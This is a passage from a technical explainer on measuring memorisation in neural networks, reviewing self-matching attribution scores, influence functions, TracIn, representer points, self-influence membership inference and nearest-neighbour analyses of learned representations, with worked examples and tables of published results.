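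The gradient dot product has the opposite problem, because it can rank another example above the query itself. Suppose the query is a cat photograph that a two-class network labels correctly with probability 0.99. The dot product of its error with itself is $2 \times 0.01^2 = 0.0002$. For another cat photograph, which the network labels "cat" with probability only 0.3, the dot product of the two errors is $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.7 = 0.014$, or 70 times as much. If the two hidden representations have the same length, the second photograph outranks the query when their cosine exceeds 1/70, so nearly any resemblance is enough.

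### Sentences submitted as their own queries

Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tried this on text in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*. They expected a good relevance score to return a training sentence when the query was that sentence or one very close to it. They fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model, on two datasets. The first was SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 6,920 training sentences labelled as positive or negative. The second was a set of 10,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The classifiers' accuracy was 90.6% on SST and 71.2% on MNLI.

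The queries were the training sentences and three kinds of edited copy. One had a random token (a word or part of a word) added, one had a random token removed, and one had a token replaced by a random one. For MNLI, both sentences in each pair were edited. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the original training example was the closest match.

| Score | SST, unchanged | SST, token removed | MNLI, unchanged | MNLI, token removed |
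|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 100 | 66.5 | 100 | 36.7 |
| Cosine | 100 | 67.3 | 100 | 38.1 |
| Dot product | 0.73 | 0.47 | 1.30 | 3.49 |
| Gradient cosine | 95.9 | 65.3 | 92.5 | 32.8 |
| Relative influence | 95.8 | 65.0 | 92.5 | 32.6 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.10 |
| Influence function | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.02 |
| Representer points | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.01 |

Relative influence is the influence function rescaled into a cosine similarity. The representer point method divides a prediction into weighted contributions from the training examples, giving more weight to examples the network fits badly.

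Every score that normalises the vectors by length, or measures distance, usually recovers the original, while every score that keeps the lengths almost never does. On SST, a rate of 0.01% is about one sentence in the whole training set. Pezeshkpour and colleagues attribute the failures to a few training examples with very large gradients, which rank highest for any query. (They list the gradient cosine among the scores that failed, but according to their table it was the gradient dot product.) Hanawa and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10, where a handful of training images with very large gradients kept appearing as explanations for photographs of unrelated classes.

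The two perfect recovery rates for unchanged sentences are not evidence for the similarity scores, although Pezeshkpour and colleagues count the high recovery rates in their favour. The rates are perfect because each sentence is compared with itself, so an untrained copy of BERT would also have scored 100%.

The gradient cosine missed 4.1% of the unchanged sentences on SST and 7.5% on MNLI. Counting a match anywhere in the top ten raised the success rate only to 96.0% on SST and left it at 92.5% on MNLI. This would be expected if the missed sentences were misclassified training examples, which score negatively against themselves and so rank far down the list. If so, the classifiers' training accuracies were about 96% and 92.5%, and subtracting the test accuracies gives average memorisation scores of roughly 0.05 on SST and 0.21 on MNLI. The MNLI classifier would then have memorised about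 four times as much on average, although its self-match rate was the same as the SST classifier's under distance and lower under the gradient cosine.

Edited copies make a better test, because even a distance-based search can fail to return the original. When one token was removed from MNLI examples, the nearest training example was the original in little more than a third of cases. But the result depends on how far the edit moves the representation compared with the gaps between neighbouring examples, and a network could keep those movements small without having memorised anything. Adding held-out sentences to the search pool without training on them would provide a control, by showing whether a search with their edited copies retrieves the originals just as often.

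The results for added and replaced tokens are hard to interpret. Replacing a token removes the original, so it should do at least as much damage as removal, yet Euclidean distance still recovered 99.9% of the SST sentences and all of the MNLI pairs. For most scores, the figures match those for unchanged sentences or differ by 0.1. Perhaps these edits barely altered what the classifier received.

Another of their experiments suggests that self-recovery is a poor guide to whether a score finds influential training examples. For each of 50 test inputs, they removed the 500 training examples that each score ranked highest, retrained the classifier, and measured the drop in the probability of its original prediction. On MNLI, the average drop was 0.446 for the gradient dot product and 0.266 for Euclidean distance, compared with 0.029 for random removal. The gradient dot product thus found the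 more influential set, even though it had never returned a training pair as its own top match. When they removed only 50 examples, the order reversed, with drops of 0.022 for the gradient dot product and 0.102 for Euclidean distance, so the experiment doesn't show that the gradient dot product is better overall.

### Records that explain themselves under retraining

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested self-matches by deleting each training record in turn, retraining the model, and recording how much the prediction for the query changed. The explanation consists of the $k$ records whose deletion changed the prediction most, in either direction. They call a training record self-revealing if it is among the $k$ records that explain its own prediction. Because there are only two labels and the score ignores the direction of the change, it makes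 no difference whether the query carries its true or its predicted label, so misclassified records can match themselves under this score.

Shokri and colleagues kept to small datasets and logistic regression because retraining once per record is slow. Logistic regression is a simple classifier that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The Adult dataset comes from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The hospital dataset describes diabetic patients, and the task is to predict whether they will be readmitted within 30 days. Both training sets had 2,000 records. The dog/fish dataset had 1,800 training photographs, which a pretrained network had converted into hidden representations. They ran every experiment ten times. The table gives the percentage of records that were self-revealing, for whole datasets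 and for selected groups.

| Group | Share of data | $k=1$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog/fish, all** | 100% | 16 | 24 | 28 |
| Birds | 0.6% | 64 | 84 | 86 |
| Clownfish | 1% | 14 | 30 | 33 |
| Lionfish | 1% | 9 | 31 | 43 |
| **Hospital, all** | 100% | 33 | 63 | 75 |
| Aged 0 to 10 | 0.2% | 61 | 100 | 100 |
| Asian American | 0.6% | 33 | 70 | 95 |
| **Adult, all** | 100% | 10 | 21 | 28 |
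| Aged 10 to 20 | 5% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 3% | 21 | 40 | 48 |

If the ranking were random, one record in 2,000 (0.05%) would be its own closest match. Even the lowest overall rate, 10% on Adult, is 200 times that. But most records were not their own closest match, so a self-match here could give an engineer some information.

The differences between groups suggest that a photograph tends to be returned as its own closest match when few others could have taught the model to label a similar image the same way. The bird photographs showed birds eating fish but were labelled "fish", so deleting one of them changes the model's prediction for that photograph more than deleting any other does. Photographs of a bear and a beaver eating fish were also repeatedly returned as their own closest match, as was one of a fish with a more prominent dog. Clownfish are as rare as lionfish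 and nearly as rare as birds, but they look like ordinary fish apart from their colouring, and at $k=1$ their photographs were returned as their own closest match slightly less often than the average photograph.

Young people in the Adult dataset are the opposite case. Only three of the 2,510 people under 20 in the full dataset earned more than $50,000, and none of those three was in any of the training sets. Every young person the model trained on therefore had the same label, which age alone was enough to predict. Deleting one young person's record changes almost nothing, because about a hundred others in the training set support the same prediction. Records that the model fits less well, even ones quite unlike the young person's, therefore affect the prediction more than that person's own record does.

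Rarity thus matters less than whether other records support the label. Shokri and colleagues relate their results to earlier findings that models tend to memorise outliers, and call their own findings preliminary. The pattern also fits Feldman's long-tail argument that the examples worth memorising are the only ones of their kind. But Shokri and colleagues did not calculate memorisation scores, so the link is indirect. Some of the groups are also tiny, since a share of 0.2% is about four children in a training set of 2,000.

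At $k=1$, birds were returned as their own closest match about four times as often as other photographs, so a self-match multiplies the odds that a photograph shows a bird by about four. But a training set of 1,800 has only about 11 birds. About 7 of them self-match, out of some 288 photographs that do. A self-match therefore raises the chance that the photograph shows a bird from 0.6% to about 2.4%. The other 281 will include some unusual photographs, but it would be surprising if the model had memorised all 281.

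The hospital data give another reason for caution. An early version of the preprint reports that neural networks trained on these records never had a gap of more than 0.1 between training and test accuracy. If the logistic regression had a similar gap, its average memorisation score was at most about 0.1, although a third of the records were their own top explanation. Coming first only means that no other record has a larger effect on the prediction. All the effects can be minute, and something still has to come first. (The size of a record's effect on itself, its self-influence, is a better measure.)

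The rates also depend on the size of the training set. As Shokri and colleagues added records, the share of self-revealing records fell slowly but their number rose. A rate of 16% for 1,800 photographs therefore can't be assumed to hold for 60,000.

The experiment is not widely known. It appears in preprint versions of the paper, one of which includes it only in the supplementary material. The abstract of the version published in 2021 covers only feature-based explanations, which score the parts of an input instead of the training examples. This may be why *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, cites the paper only for leaks through feature-based explanations.

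### What to report instead

A self-match is more informative when reported with its margin, which is the query's score against itself minus the highest score of any other training example. In the two-vector example above, the margin is 4.25 under squared distance and 0.014 under cosine, so a margin means little until one compares it with the margins of other training examples under the same score.

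The margin between the top score and the runner-up is most useful for influence scores. Suppose deleting one photograph from the training set changes its own predicted probability by 0.30, and deleting any other photograph changes it by at most 0.02. For a second photograph, the two figures are 0.021 and 0.020. Both are self-matches at $k=1$, but only the first prediction depends heavily on a single training example. The top score alone is less helpful. Shokri and colleagues found that the highest influence scores had similar distributions for training and test queries, and that a clear difference appeared only after they set aside the self-revealing records.

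Under Euclidean distance, the query's score against itself is always zero, so the margin is the squared distance to the nearest other example. The engineer might as well exclude the query from the search and report that example instead. She should exclude the query by its position in the dataset, because discarding everything at distance zero would also hide exact duplicates.

The neighbour found this way can help reveal memorisation, especially if its label differs from the query's. On the line of six points, 4.1 is the only point whose nearest other point has a different label, and also the only one with a memorisation score of 1. For a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, the label of the nearest other example completely determines the score, because removing a point from the search is the same as removing it from training.

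For a neural network, excluding the hairless cat from the search doesn't undo its effect on the parameters. Training may already have moved its representation close to those of ordinary cats, as Feldman and Zhang's experiment with a frozen representation suggests. Its nearest other example would then be a tabby with the same label. To find out whether this had happened, the engineer would have to repeat the search with a reference model.

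## Self-influence as a measure of memorisation

Self-influence is the size of a training example's effect on the model's prediction for that example. It is much closer to memorisation than nearest-example matching is, because an example can be its own closest match even when its effect on the prediction is minute. Feldman and Zhang describe their memorisation score as a self-influence because it is an example's influence on the network's accuracy on that same example. They trained thousands of networks to measure it. Several methods estimate self-influence from a single training run, but the best known of them can fail badly on the examples that a network has memorised.

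### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start from a model whose parameters $\hat\theta$ minimise the average training loss $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$ instead, and call the new parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

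$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Let $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ be the change in the parameters, which is small when $\epsilon$ is small. The first term is then approximately $\nabla R(\hat\theta) + H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Since $\hat\theta$ was a minimum, $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero. The second term is approximately $\epsilon g_z$, where $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$ at $\hat\theta$, because the correction involves $\epsilon$ times $\Delta$ and is negligible. This leaves $H\Delta + \epsilon g_z \approx 0$, or

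$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} g_z.$$

The loss on a query changes by approximately its own gradient $g_q$ times $\Delta$. Removing $z$ altogether corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so removal should raise the query's loss by about $\frac{1}{n} g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z$. For self-influence, the query is the training example itself, with its label from the dataset:

$$\mathrm{SI}(z) = \frac{1}{n}\, g_z^\top H^{-1} g_z.$$

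(Some papers reverse the sign or leave out $1/n$.) Self-influence is never negative at a proper minimum, so the formula never predicts that removing an example would lower the model's loss on that example.

The score is large when the gradient is large, which usually means that the model fits the example poorly. It is also large when the gradient points in a direction where the average loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as measuring the other examples' "resistance" to a removal. If removing one cat would change the parameters in a way that raises the loss on thousands of other cats, the curvature is high and the score is low.

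The calculation is demanding because a network with 1.6 million parameters has a Hessian with about 2.6 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing out the Hessian by approximating $H^{-1}g_q$ through repeated multiplications, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. One such approximation is enough to compute the influence of every training example on a single query. Ranking a training set by self-influence takes more computation because each example needs its own approximation.

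### Where the estimate breaks down

Linear regression is simple enough that we can compare the estimate with the true value. A least-squares line through the origin, fitted to four points with $x = 1, 1, 1, 5$ and $y = 1, 1, 1, 10$, has slope $53/28$, or about 1.89. At $x = 5$ the line predicts 9.46, leaving a residual of 0.54.

With the loss defined as half the squared residual, the gradient at the last point is $-0.54 \times 5 = -2.68$, and the Hessian is the average of $x^2$, which is 7. Removing the point should therefore lower the slope by $2.68/(4 \times 7) = 0.096$ and the prediction at $x = 5$ by 0.48. But the other three points lie exactly on a line of slope 1, so the prediction actually drops by 4.46, to 5, which is 5 below the point's label.

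| | Each point at $x = 1$ | Point at $x = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 1/28 | 25/28 |
| Size of residual, point included | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Size of residual, point removed | 0.93 | 5 |
| Estimated change in its own prediction | 0.032 | 0.48 |
| True change | 0.033 | 4.46 |

Leverage is a point's share of the sum of squares $\sum x^2$, and measures how closely the fitted line follows that point. The estimate is about 4% too low for the ordinary points, but for the last point it is only 11% of the true effect. The estimated rise in the last point's own loss is even less accurate, at 0.26 when the true rise is 12.36.

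Suppose a point has leverage $h$ and the model misses it by $M$ when trained without it. Including the point in training changes its prediction by $hM$, but the first-order estimate of that change is $h(1-h)M$. For a fixed $M$, the estimate grows with leverage until $h = 1/2$ and then shrinks. An estimate close to zero can therefore mean that the other points determined the prediction, or that the point determined it almost alone.

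In linear regression, dividing the estimate by $1-h$ gives the exact answer. Deep networks have a similar problem but no exact correction. If a network has memorised the hairless cat so well that it gives "cat" a probability of 0.999, its gradient on that photograph is almost zero, so the formula tends to give the photograph a low score.

### Adding up the effects during training

TracIn partly avoids this problem by using gradients from earlier in training, before the network has fitted the example. It comes from Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. In the simplest form of training, each step uses one example $z$ and moves the parameters by $-\eta\, g_z$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The query's loss then falls by about $\eta\, \langle g_q, g_z \rangle$. TracIn adds up these amounts over all the steps that used $z$. When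 the query is $z$ itself, the total is

$$\sum_{t} \eta_t \lVert g_z(\theta_t) \rVert^2,$$

with the sum running over those steps. No Hessian is required.

Recomputing a gradient for every step would require replaying the whole training run, so the practical version uses a few saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. On MNIST, Pruthi and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss levels off.

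The line example shows the benefit. At a starting slope of zero, the squared gradient is 2,500 for the point at $x = 5$ and 1 for each of the others. By the end of training, these values are 7.2 and 0.8. But a large early gradient doesn't establish memorisation either. If the point at $x = 5$ were $(5, 5)$ instead, its squared gradient would start at 625, even though the model would predict it correctly after training on only the other three. TracIn counts the reductions in loss from an example's own training steps, including those that other examples would have produced without it. Pruthi and colleagues regard this as an advantage when the training set contains near-copies, because deleting one copy usually has no effect.

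The approximations also matter. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the assumption of one example per step unrealistic because training that way would be far too slow. Pruthi and colleagues handle steps with several examples by giving each example its share of the step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

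### Representer points

The representer method uses only the final layer. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, add a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of that layer's squared weights to the loss. Setting the gradient to zero then shows that the weights are a sum over the training examples. In the notation used earlier for hidden representations and label probabilities, the network's score for label $c$ on a query, before conversion to a probability, is

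$$\sum_i \alpha_{i,c} \langle h_i, h_q \rangle, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e_{y_i} - p_i}{2\lambda n}.$$

Each term is one training example's contribution, so an example's contribution to the score for its own label is $(1 - p_y)\lVert h \rVert^2 / (2\lambda n)$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives that label.

Yeh and colleagues look for suspicious examples by ranking them on the weight $\alpha$ for their own label. With cross-entropy loss, that weight is proportional to $1 - p_y$, so it gives the same ranking as training loss and ignores how much support other examples provide. The decomposition also treats the hidden representations as fixed. This seriously limits it as a measure of memorisation, because retraining only the final layer revealed almost none of the memorised images in Feldman and Zhang's experiment.

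### Finding wrong labels

Researchers usually test self-scores by deliberately mislabelling some examples and checking whether they rank near the top. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails used to train a logistic regression spam classifier. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence first found the flipped labels faster than checking by highest loss or at random. Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a task separating cars from horses. Their weights found as many of the errors as influence functions did, and correcting labels in the order of those weights gave better test accuracy.

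Pruthi and colleagues used a deeper network on CIFAR-10, changing 10% of the labels to the most plausible wrong answer and retraining. More than 80% of the changed labels were in the top 20% of the TracIn ranking, compared with under 50% for influence functions and for representer points. The network's training accuracy was 99.6%, so it must have fitted, and in the ordinary sense memorised, at least 96% of the wrong labels. Influence functions and representer points, which are computed at the end of training, still left most of the wrong labels outside the top 20%. Vanishing gradients are a likely reason, but the comparison is imperfect because the influence functions and TracIn both used only the last layer.

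Even the TracIn result leaves a lot of checking to do. Of the 10,000 images in the top 20%, a little over 4,000 had a changed label. The rest could be false alarms or correctly labelled but unusual images, like the hairless cat, that the network had also memorised. The experiment can't distinguish these. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, by Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), includes a small check on original labels, in which they judged 16 of the 20 MNIST digits with the highest self-influence to be mislabelled or ambiguous.

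A network may also fail to learn a wrong label, such as "dog" for a photograph of an ordinary tabby. The network has not memorised the label, but the photograph can still rank high on any of these scores because its loss and gradient are large.

### How well do the scores track memorisation?

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) uses an influence function as its memorisation score for text classifiers, measuring the change in the probability of the correct label rather than in the loss. It justifies this on the grounds that influence and memorisation both concern what happens to an example's prediction when that example counts for less. However, the line of four points shows that slightly reducing an example's weight can have a very different effect from removing it entirely.

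*Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (2022) compared TracIn self-influence with a separate measure of whether a network had memorised a feature that occurred in only one training image. On MNIST, the correlation was 0.43 across the 15 images with the highest self-influence and the 15 with the lowest. Choosing images from the two extremes tends to inflate a correlation, so 0.43 is weak evidence that the two measures agree. There was no strong correlation on CIFAR-10 or on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and networks often memorised the unique feature in images with low self-influence. This is evidence against using low self-influence to certify that a network has memorised nothing private. It is less relevant to Feldman's score, which concerns labels.

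### Fragile estimates, or a different question?

The best-known criticism comes from Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. For each test image they chose, they selected the training images with the highest estimated influence on it and retrained the network without each one in turn. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects, which is 1 if the two orders agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The networks range from about 2,600 parameters in the top row to 25 million in the bottom row, and all were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

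| Network | MNIST, highest-loss image | MNIST, median-loss image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss image | CIFAR-10, median-loss image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

On ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues partly blame the sharper curvature of deeper networks, which makes the first-order approximation less accurate. Koh and Liang achieved a correlation of 0.86 with a neural network, but that network had only 2,616 parameters.

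Each figure in the table is for one test image and 40 training images, so the individual numbers are uncertain, but the overall decline is hard to dismiss. The retraining was also noisy. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet network for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing anything, the loss on one test image changed by 0.679. The effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million could easily be too small to detect against a change of that size. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the cause of the fragility unclear and re-examined the metrics and procedures used to validate the estimates.

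Bae and colleagues raised a more basic issue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). As Zhu and Cangelosi summarise it, influence functions disagree with retraining in neural networks but may still agree with another quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. Roughly, this describes how the trained network would change if one adjusted it to discount an example while keeping its parameters and its other predictions close to what they were. If they do agree, influence estimates can be accurate for this quantity without accurately measuring memorisation. The memorisation score compares networks trained on the hairless cat with networks trained without it, and adjusting a network of the first kind while keeping it close to its original state need not produce one of the second kind.

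These tests all concern effects on other images. An example often affects its own prediction far more than it affects predictions for other examples, so noise from retraining should be less of a problem for self-influence. But the first-order error is likely to be worse.

High-loss examples are another problem because their large gradients inflate the scores, as *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) also notes. For this reason, Pruthi and colleagues left misclassified training examples out of their lists of explanations. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients helps when comparing different examples, but it is useless for self-influence because every example would then score 1, which removes the information in the gradient's length along with the distortion.

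Newer methods mostly improve the calculation. Training rarely stops at an exact minimum, so the loss can still curve downwards in some directions, which makes the original Hessian-based formula unreliable. Zhu and Cangelosi recommend replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton approximation, which never has downward curvature, and adding a small constant called damping. EK-FAC makes this practical by splitting each layer's part of the matrix into two much smaller matrices. However, damping makes the score a worse measure of memorisation, because it shrinks the score most in the flattest directions, where other examples constrain the parameters least.

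Zhu and Cangelosi tested their estimates by training on 100 random halves of the data and checking whether the summed scores of the included images predicted the output for each test image. The average rank correlation was 0.50 for a simple network on MNIST and 0.43 for a vision transformer on photographs of food. These correlations are moderate and barely decline with network size, but they concern large groups of training images. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, likewise found that removing the most influential texts and retraining could substantially reduce unwanted behaviour in language models. SOURCE (Bae and colleagues, 2024) combines influence functions with tracing the training run, and is designed for networks that haven't fully converged or that train in several stages. None of this work shows that a single photograph's self-influence equals its memorisation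 score.

### Using self-influence to detect training examples

Cohen and Giryes, in *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions*, used the score for membership inference, deciding whether a given record was in a model's training set. Their attack calculates $g^\top H^{-1} g$ for the record, with a minus sign that doesn't affect the argument. It classifies the record as a member if the score is within a range and the network predicts the record's label correctly. The attacker sets the range using records whose membership is already known.

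Cohen and Giryes found that members' self-influence scores clustered near zero, while those of non-members could be extreme. This is the opposite of what we would expect if high self-influence meant memorisation. The line of four points shows why. The point $(5, 10)$ has a score of 1.02 when it is in the training set, but 625 when the model is trained on only the other three points, because that model's prediction is off by 5. For one of the points at $x = 1$, the two scores are 0.11 and 0.10, so they give almost no information about membership. The score is a poor guide to memorisation on its own, but comparing it with the score from a model trained without the example can be very informative.

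They attacked image classifiers trained on between 100 and 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They used three baselines. The gap attack labels every correctly classified image a member, the black-box attack uses the network's output probabilities, and the boundary attack measures how much an image must change before its predicted label does. For the ResNet18 networks, the table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on members and on non-members. Guessing would score 0.5.

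| Dataset and training images | Gap | Black-box | Boundary | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 0.707 | 0.833 | 0.849 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10, 25,000 | 0.616 | 0.789 | 0.764 | 0.777 |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 | 0.882 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-100, 25,000 | 0.762 | 0.927 | 0.888 | 0.949 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 5,000 | 0.953 | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.997 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 25,000 | 0.877 | 0.978 | 0.971 | 0.964 |

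Self-influence had the best result for 17 of the 20 ResNet18 networks and tied for best for another. The two networks where it did not have the best result were both trained on 25,000 images, so its advantage may not hold on larger training sets. It almost never missed a member, but on CIFAR-10 with 25,000 training images it also flagged 45% of non-members as members.

The gap attack's accuracy is one half plus half the difference between training and test accuracy, and that difference is the average memorisation score. For the CIFAR-10 network trained on 25,000 images, the average is about 0.23. Working backwards from the self-influence attack's accuracy with the same formula gives 0.55. Self-influence therefore detects training on many images that the network would have labelled correctly anyway, perhaps because the network is more confident about images it has seen, so successful membership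 inference does not prove that the network memorised a label.

Randomly cropping and flipping the images during training weakened the attack, but Cohen and Giryes overcame this by averaging the gradients over similarly altered copies. Differentially private training, which limits each example's effect and adds noise, kept every attack's score below 0.53 but made the networks much less accurate.

The attack needs the network's parameters and its first and second derivatives, so an outsider who sees only predictions can't carry it out. An engineer checking her own network has this access. The attack took 0.66 seconds per image, compared with 0.22 milliseconds for the black-box attack. Cohen and Giryes report only slightly worse results when they set the thresholds using ten images.

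## What the neighbours of an unseen input show

A query from outside the training set can't be its own closest match, so the explanation has to return some other photograph. Suppose the 30 training photographs closest to the windowsill cat in the last hidden layer are all cats, and the network also predicts "cat". Networks agree with these neighbours very often, but the agreement depends more on the space in which the engineer measures distance than on how the network reaches its prediction. It therefore doesn't show that the network works by looking up similar photographs.

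### Networks that agree with their neighbours

Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, trained three kinds of network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: a network with a single hidden layer, the small LeNet, and the deepest, a modern image classifier called Wide-ResNet. They then fitted three simpler classifiers to each trained network's last hidden representations of the training images: a 30-nearest-neighbour classifier, logistic regression, and a support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible margin.

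On test images, all three simple classifiers were about as accurate as the network. The k-nearest-neighbour classifier gave the same label as the network more and more often as training went on, and for the deepest networks agreement approached 100%. On CIFAR-10 the Wide-ResNet scored 95.22%, and nearest-neighbour voting on its representations scored between 95.21% and 95.26% for every $k$ tested from 1 to 1,000. On CIFAR-100 the match was just as close up to $k = 150$, but not at $k = 1{,}000$, where at least half the votes must come from other classes because each class has only 500 training images.

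Cohen and colleagues conjecture that the network learns a new space adapted to the data, memorises the training set there, and predicts by something like a nearest-neighbour search in that space. On this view, memorisation and generalisation are complementary.

The first part of the conjecture is well supported, but the agreement doesn't imply the search. Logistic regression agreed with the deeper networks about as well, and once fitted it keeps only a list of weights for each class, not the training images. The classifier that stored a single cutoff for the six points on a line also agreed with one-nearest-neighbour on every possible query. If the classes form well-separated clusters, almost any sensible rule will give the same labels.

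Agreement with a lookup rule can nevertheless be a sign of learning. A network can place its training photographs of cats together by memorising each one, but it can't have memorised the windowsill cat, because training never adjusted its parameters to fit that photograph. If the network still correctly places it among cats, it must have computed the position from features that carry over from other photographs. A nearest-neighbour vote works on new images only if they land near training images of the same class, and in a learned space the network had to create that arrangement.

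The photograph must really show a cat, because a network could place a new photograph among training images labelled "cat" and predict "cat" when none of these images has anything to do with cats. This happens when the training labels are random.

### What random labels change

Cohen and colleagues repeated the comparison on networks trained with random labels, this time fitting the simple classifiers at every layer. With true labels, accuracy improved gradually from layer to layer. With random labels there was nothing to generalise, and the simple classifiers could reproduce the training labels only from the last few layers, because the earlier layers had not arranged the images by those labels.

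With $k = 30$, a training image supplies at most one of the 30 votes for its own label, so high training accuracy requires the network to map many images with the same random label close together. If $k$ were 1, every layer would have reproduced the training labels perfectly, because each training image is its own closest match unless the search excludes it.

To compare the classifiers more finely, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the neighbours' votes and the network's probabilities,

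$$D = \sum_c p_c \ln \frac{p_c}{q_c},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of neighbours labelled $c$ and $q_c$ is the probability the network gives that label. Suppose 18 of a photograph's 30 neighbours are cats and 12 are dogs. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, the divergence is zero. If it gives "cat" 0.999 and "dog" 0.001, the divergence is about 2.09, although the network and the vote still agree on the label.

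With true labels, the divergence followed the same course on training and test images throughout training. With random labels, it did so only until the network reached 100% training accuracy. After that, the divergence fell towards zero on training images, but on test images it rose and then levelled off. The split was clearest for nearest neighbours and appeared only sometimes for the other two classifiers. A similar split appeared with true labels when a network was made to overfit by training it on less data, without weight decay or data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). On CIFAR-100 it began slightly earlier, at about 90% training accuracy.

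Their summary, that networks resemble nearest-neighbour classifiers on new data only when the networks generalise, is true of the probabilities but not of the predicted labels. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on random labels still gave test images nearly the same labels as the images' neighbours did. An explanation that showed a user one neighbour with a matching label would therefore look equally convincing for a network that had learned nothing useful about the classes.

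An engineer with labelled held-out photographs can detect overfitting more simply, by comparing training accuracy with held-out accuracy. The divergence doesn't need labels for the new photographs, but it is an average over many images, so it doesn't identify which photographs the network memorised.

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, turned the layer-by-layer comparison into a score for single inputs, called prediction depth. It is the earliest layer at which the vote of an input's 30 nearest neighbours matches the network's final prediction and keeps matching it in every later layer. Inputs with a low prediction depth tended to be typical examples of their class. Across 250 networks trained on different random subsets, predictions for these inputs were also more consistent and more often correct.

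Baldock and colleagues randomised 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels. In the middle of the network, the neighbours of a mislabelled image still tended to vote for its original class, and the vote changed to the wrong label only in later layers. Neighbours from an earlier layer might therefore reveal a memorised wrong label that neighbours from the last layer would not. An image has a high depth if the vote settles on the network's final prediction only in a late layer. This isn't enough to establish memorisation, since blurred images and rare kinds of object can have a high depth too. Baldock and colleagues separate these cases by also measuring the depth in networks that didn't train on the image. A mislabelled image typically has a low depth in those networks, because it clearly looks like its true class, and a high depth in networks that had to fit the wrong label.

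### Three tests of the returned example

The voting experiments do not establish which neighbour an explanation shows. Hanawa and colleagues proposed three minimum requirements for such explanations. One, the model randomisation test, checks that the ranking depends on the trained network. Another, the identical class test, requires the top example to have the label that the network predicted for the query.

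The identical subclass test is more demanding. It merges the original classes at random into two groups, so that cats, frogs and trucks might all be "A", and trains a network to distinguish only A from B. The test then requires the top example for a correctly classified cat to be another cat, although the network never received the label "cat".

The tests covered two image, two text and two tabular datasets. Each run used 500 test inputs and was repeated ten times. The table gives average pass rates for some of the scores.

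| Score | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input, Euclidean | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Last hidden layer, Euclidean | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Last hidden layer, cosine | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| All hidden layers, cosine | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradient dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
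| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

For comparison, a method that picks training examples at random passes either test about one time in ten when there are ten equally common classes, according to the formula in *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024).

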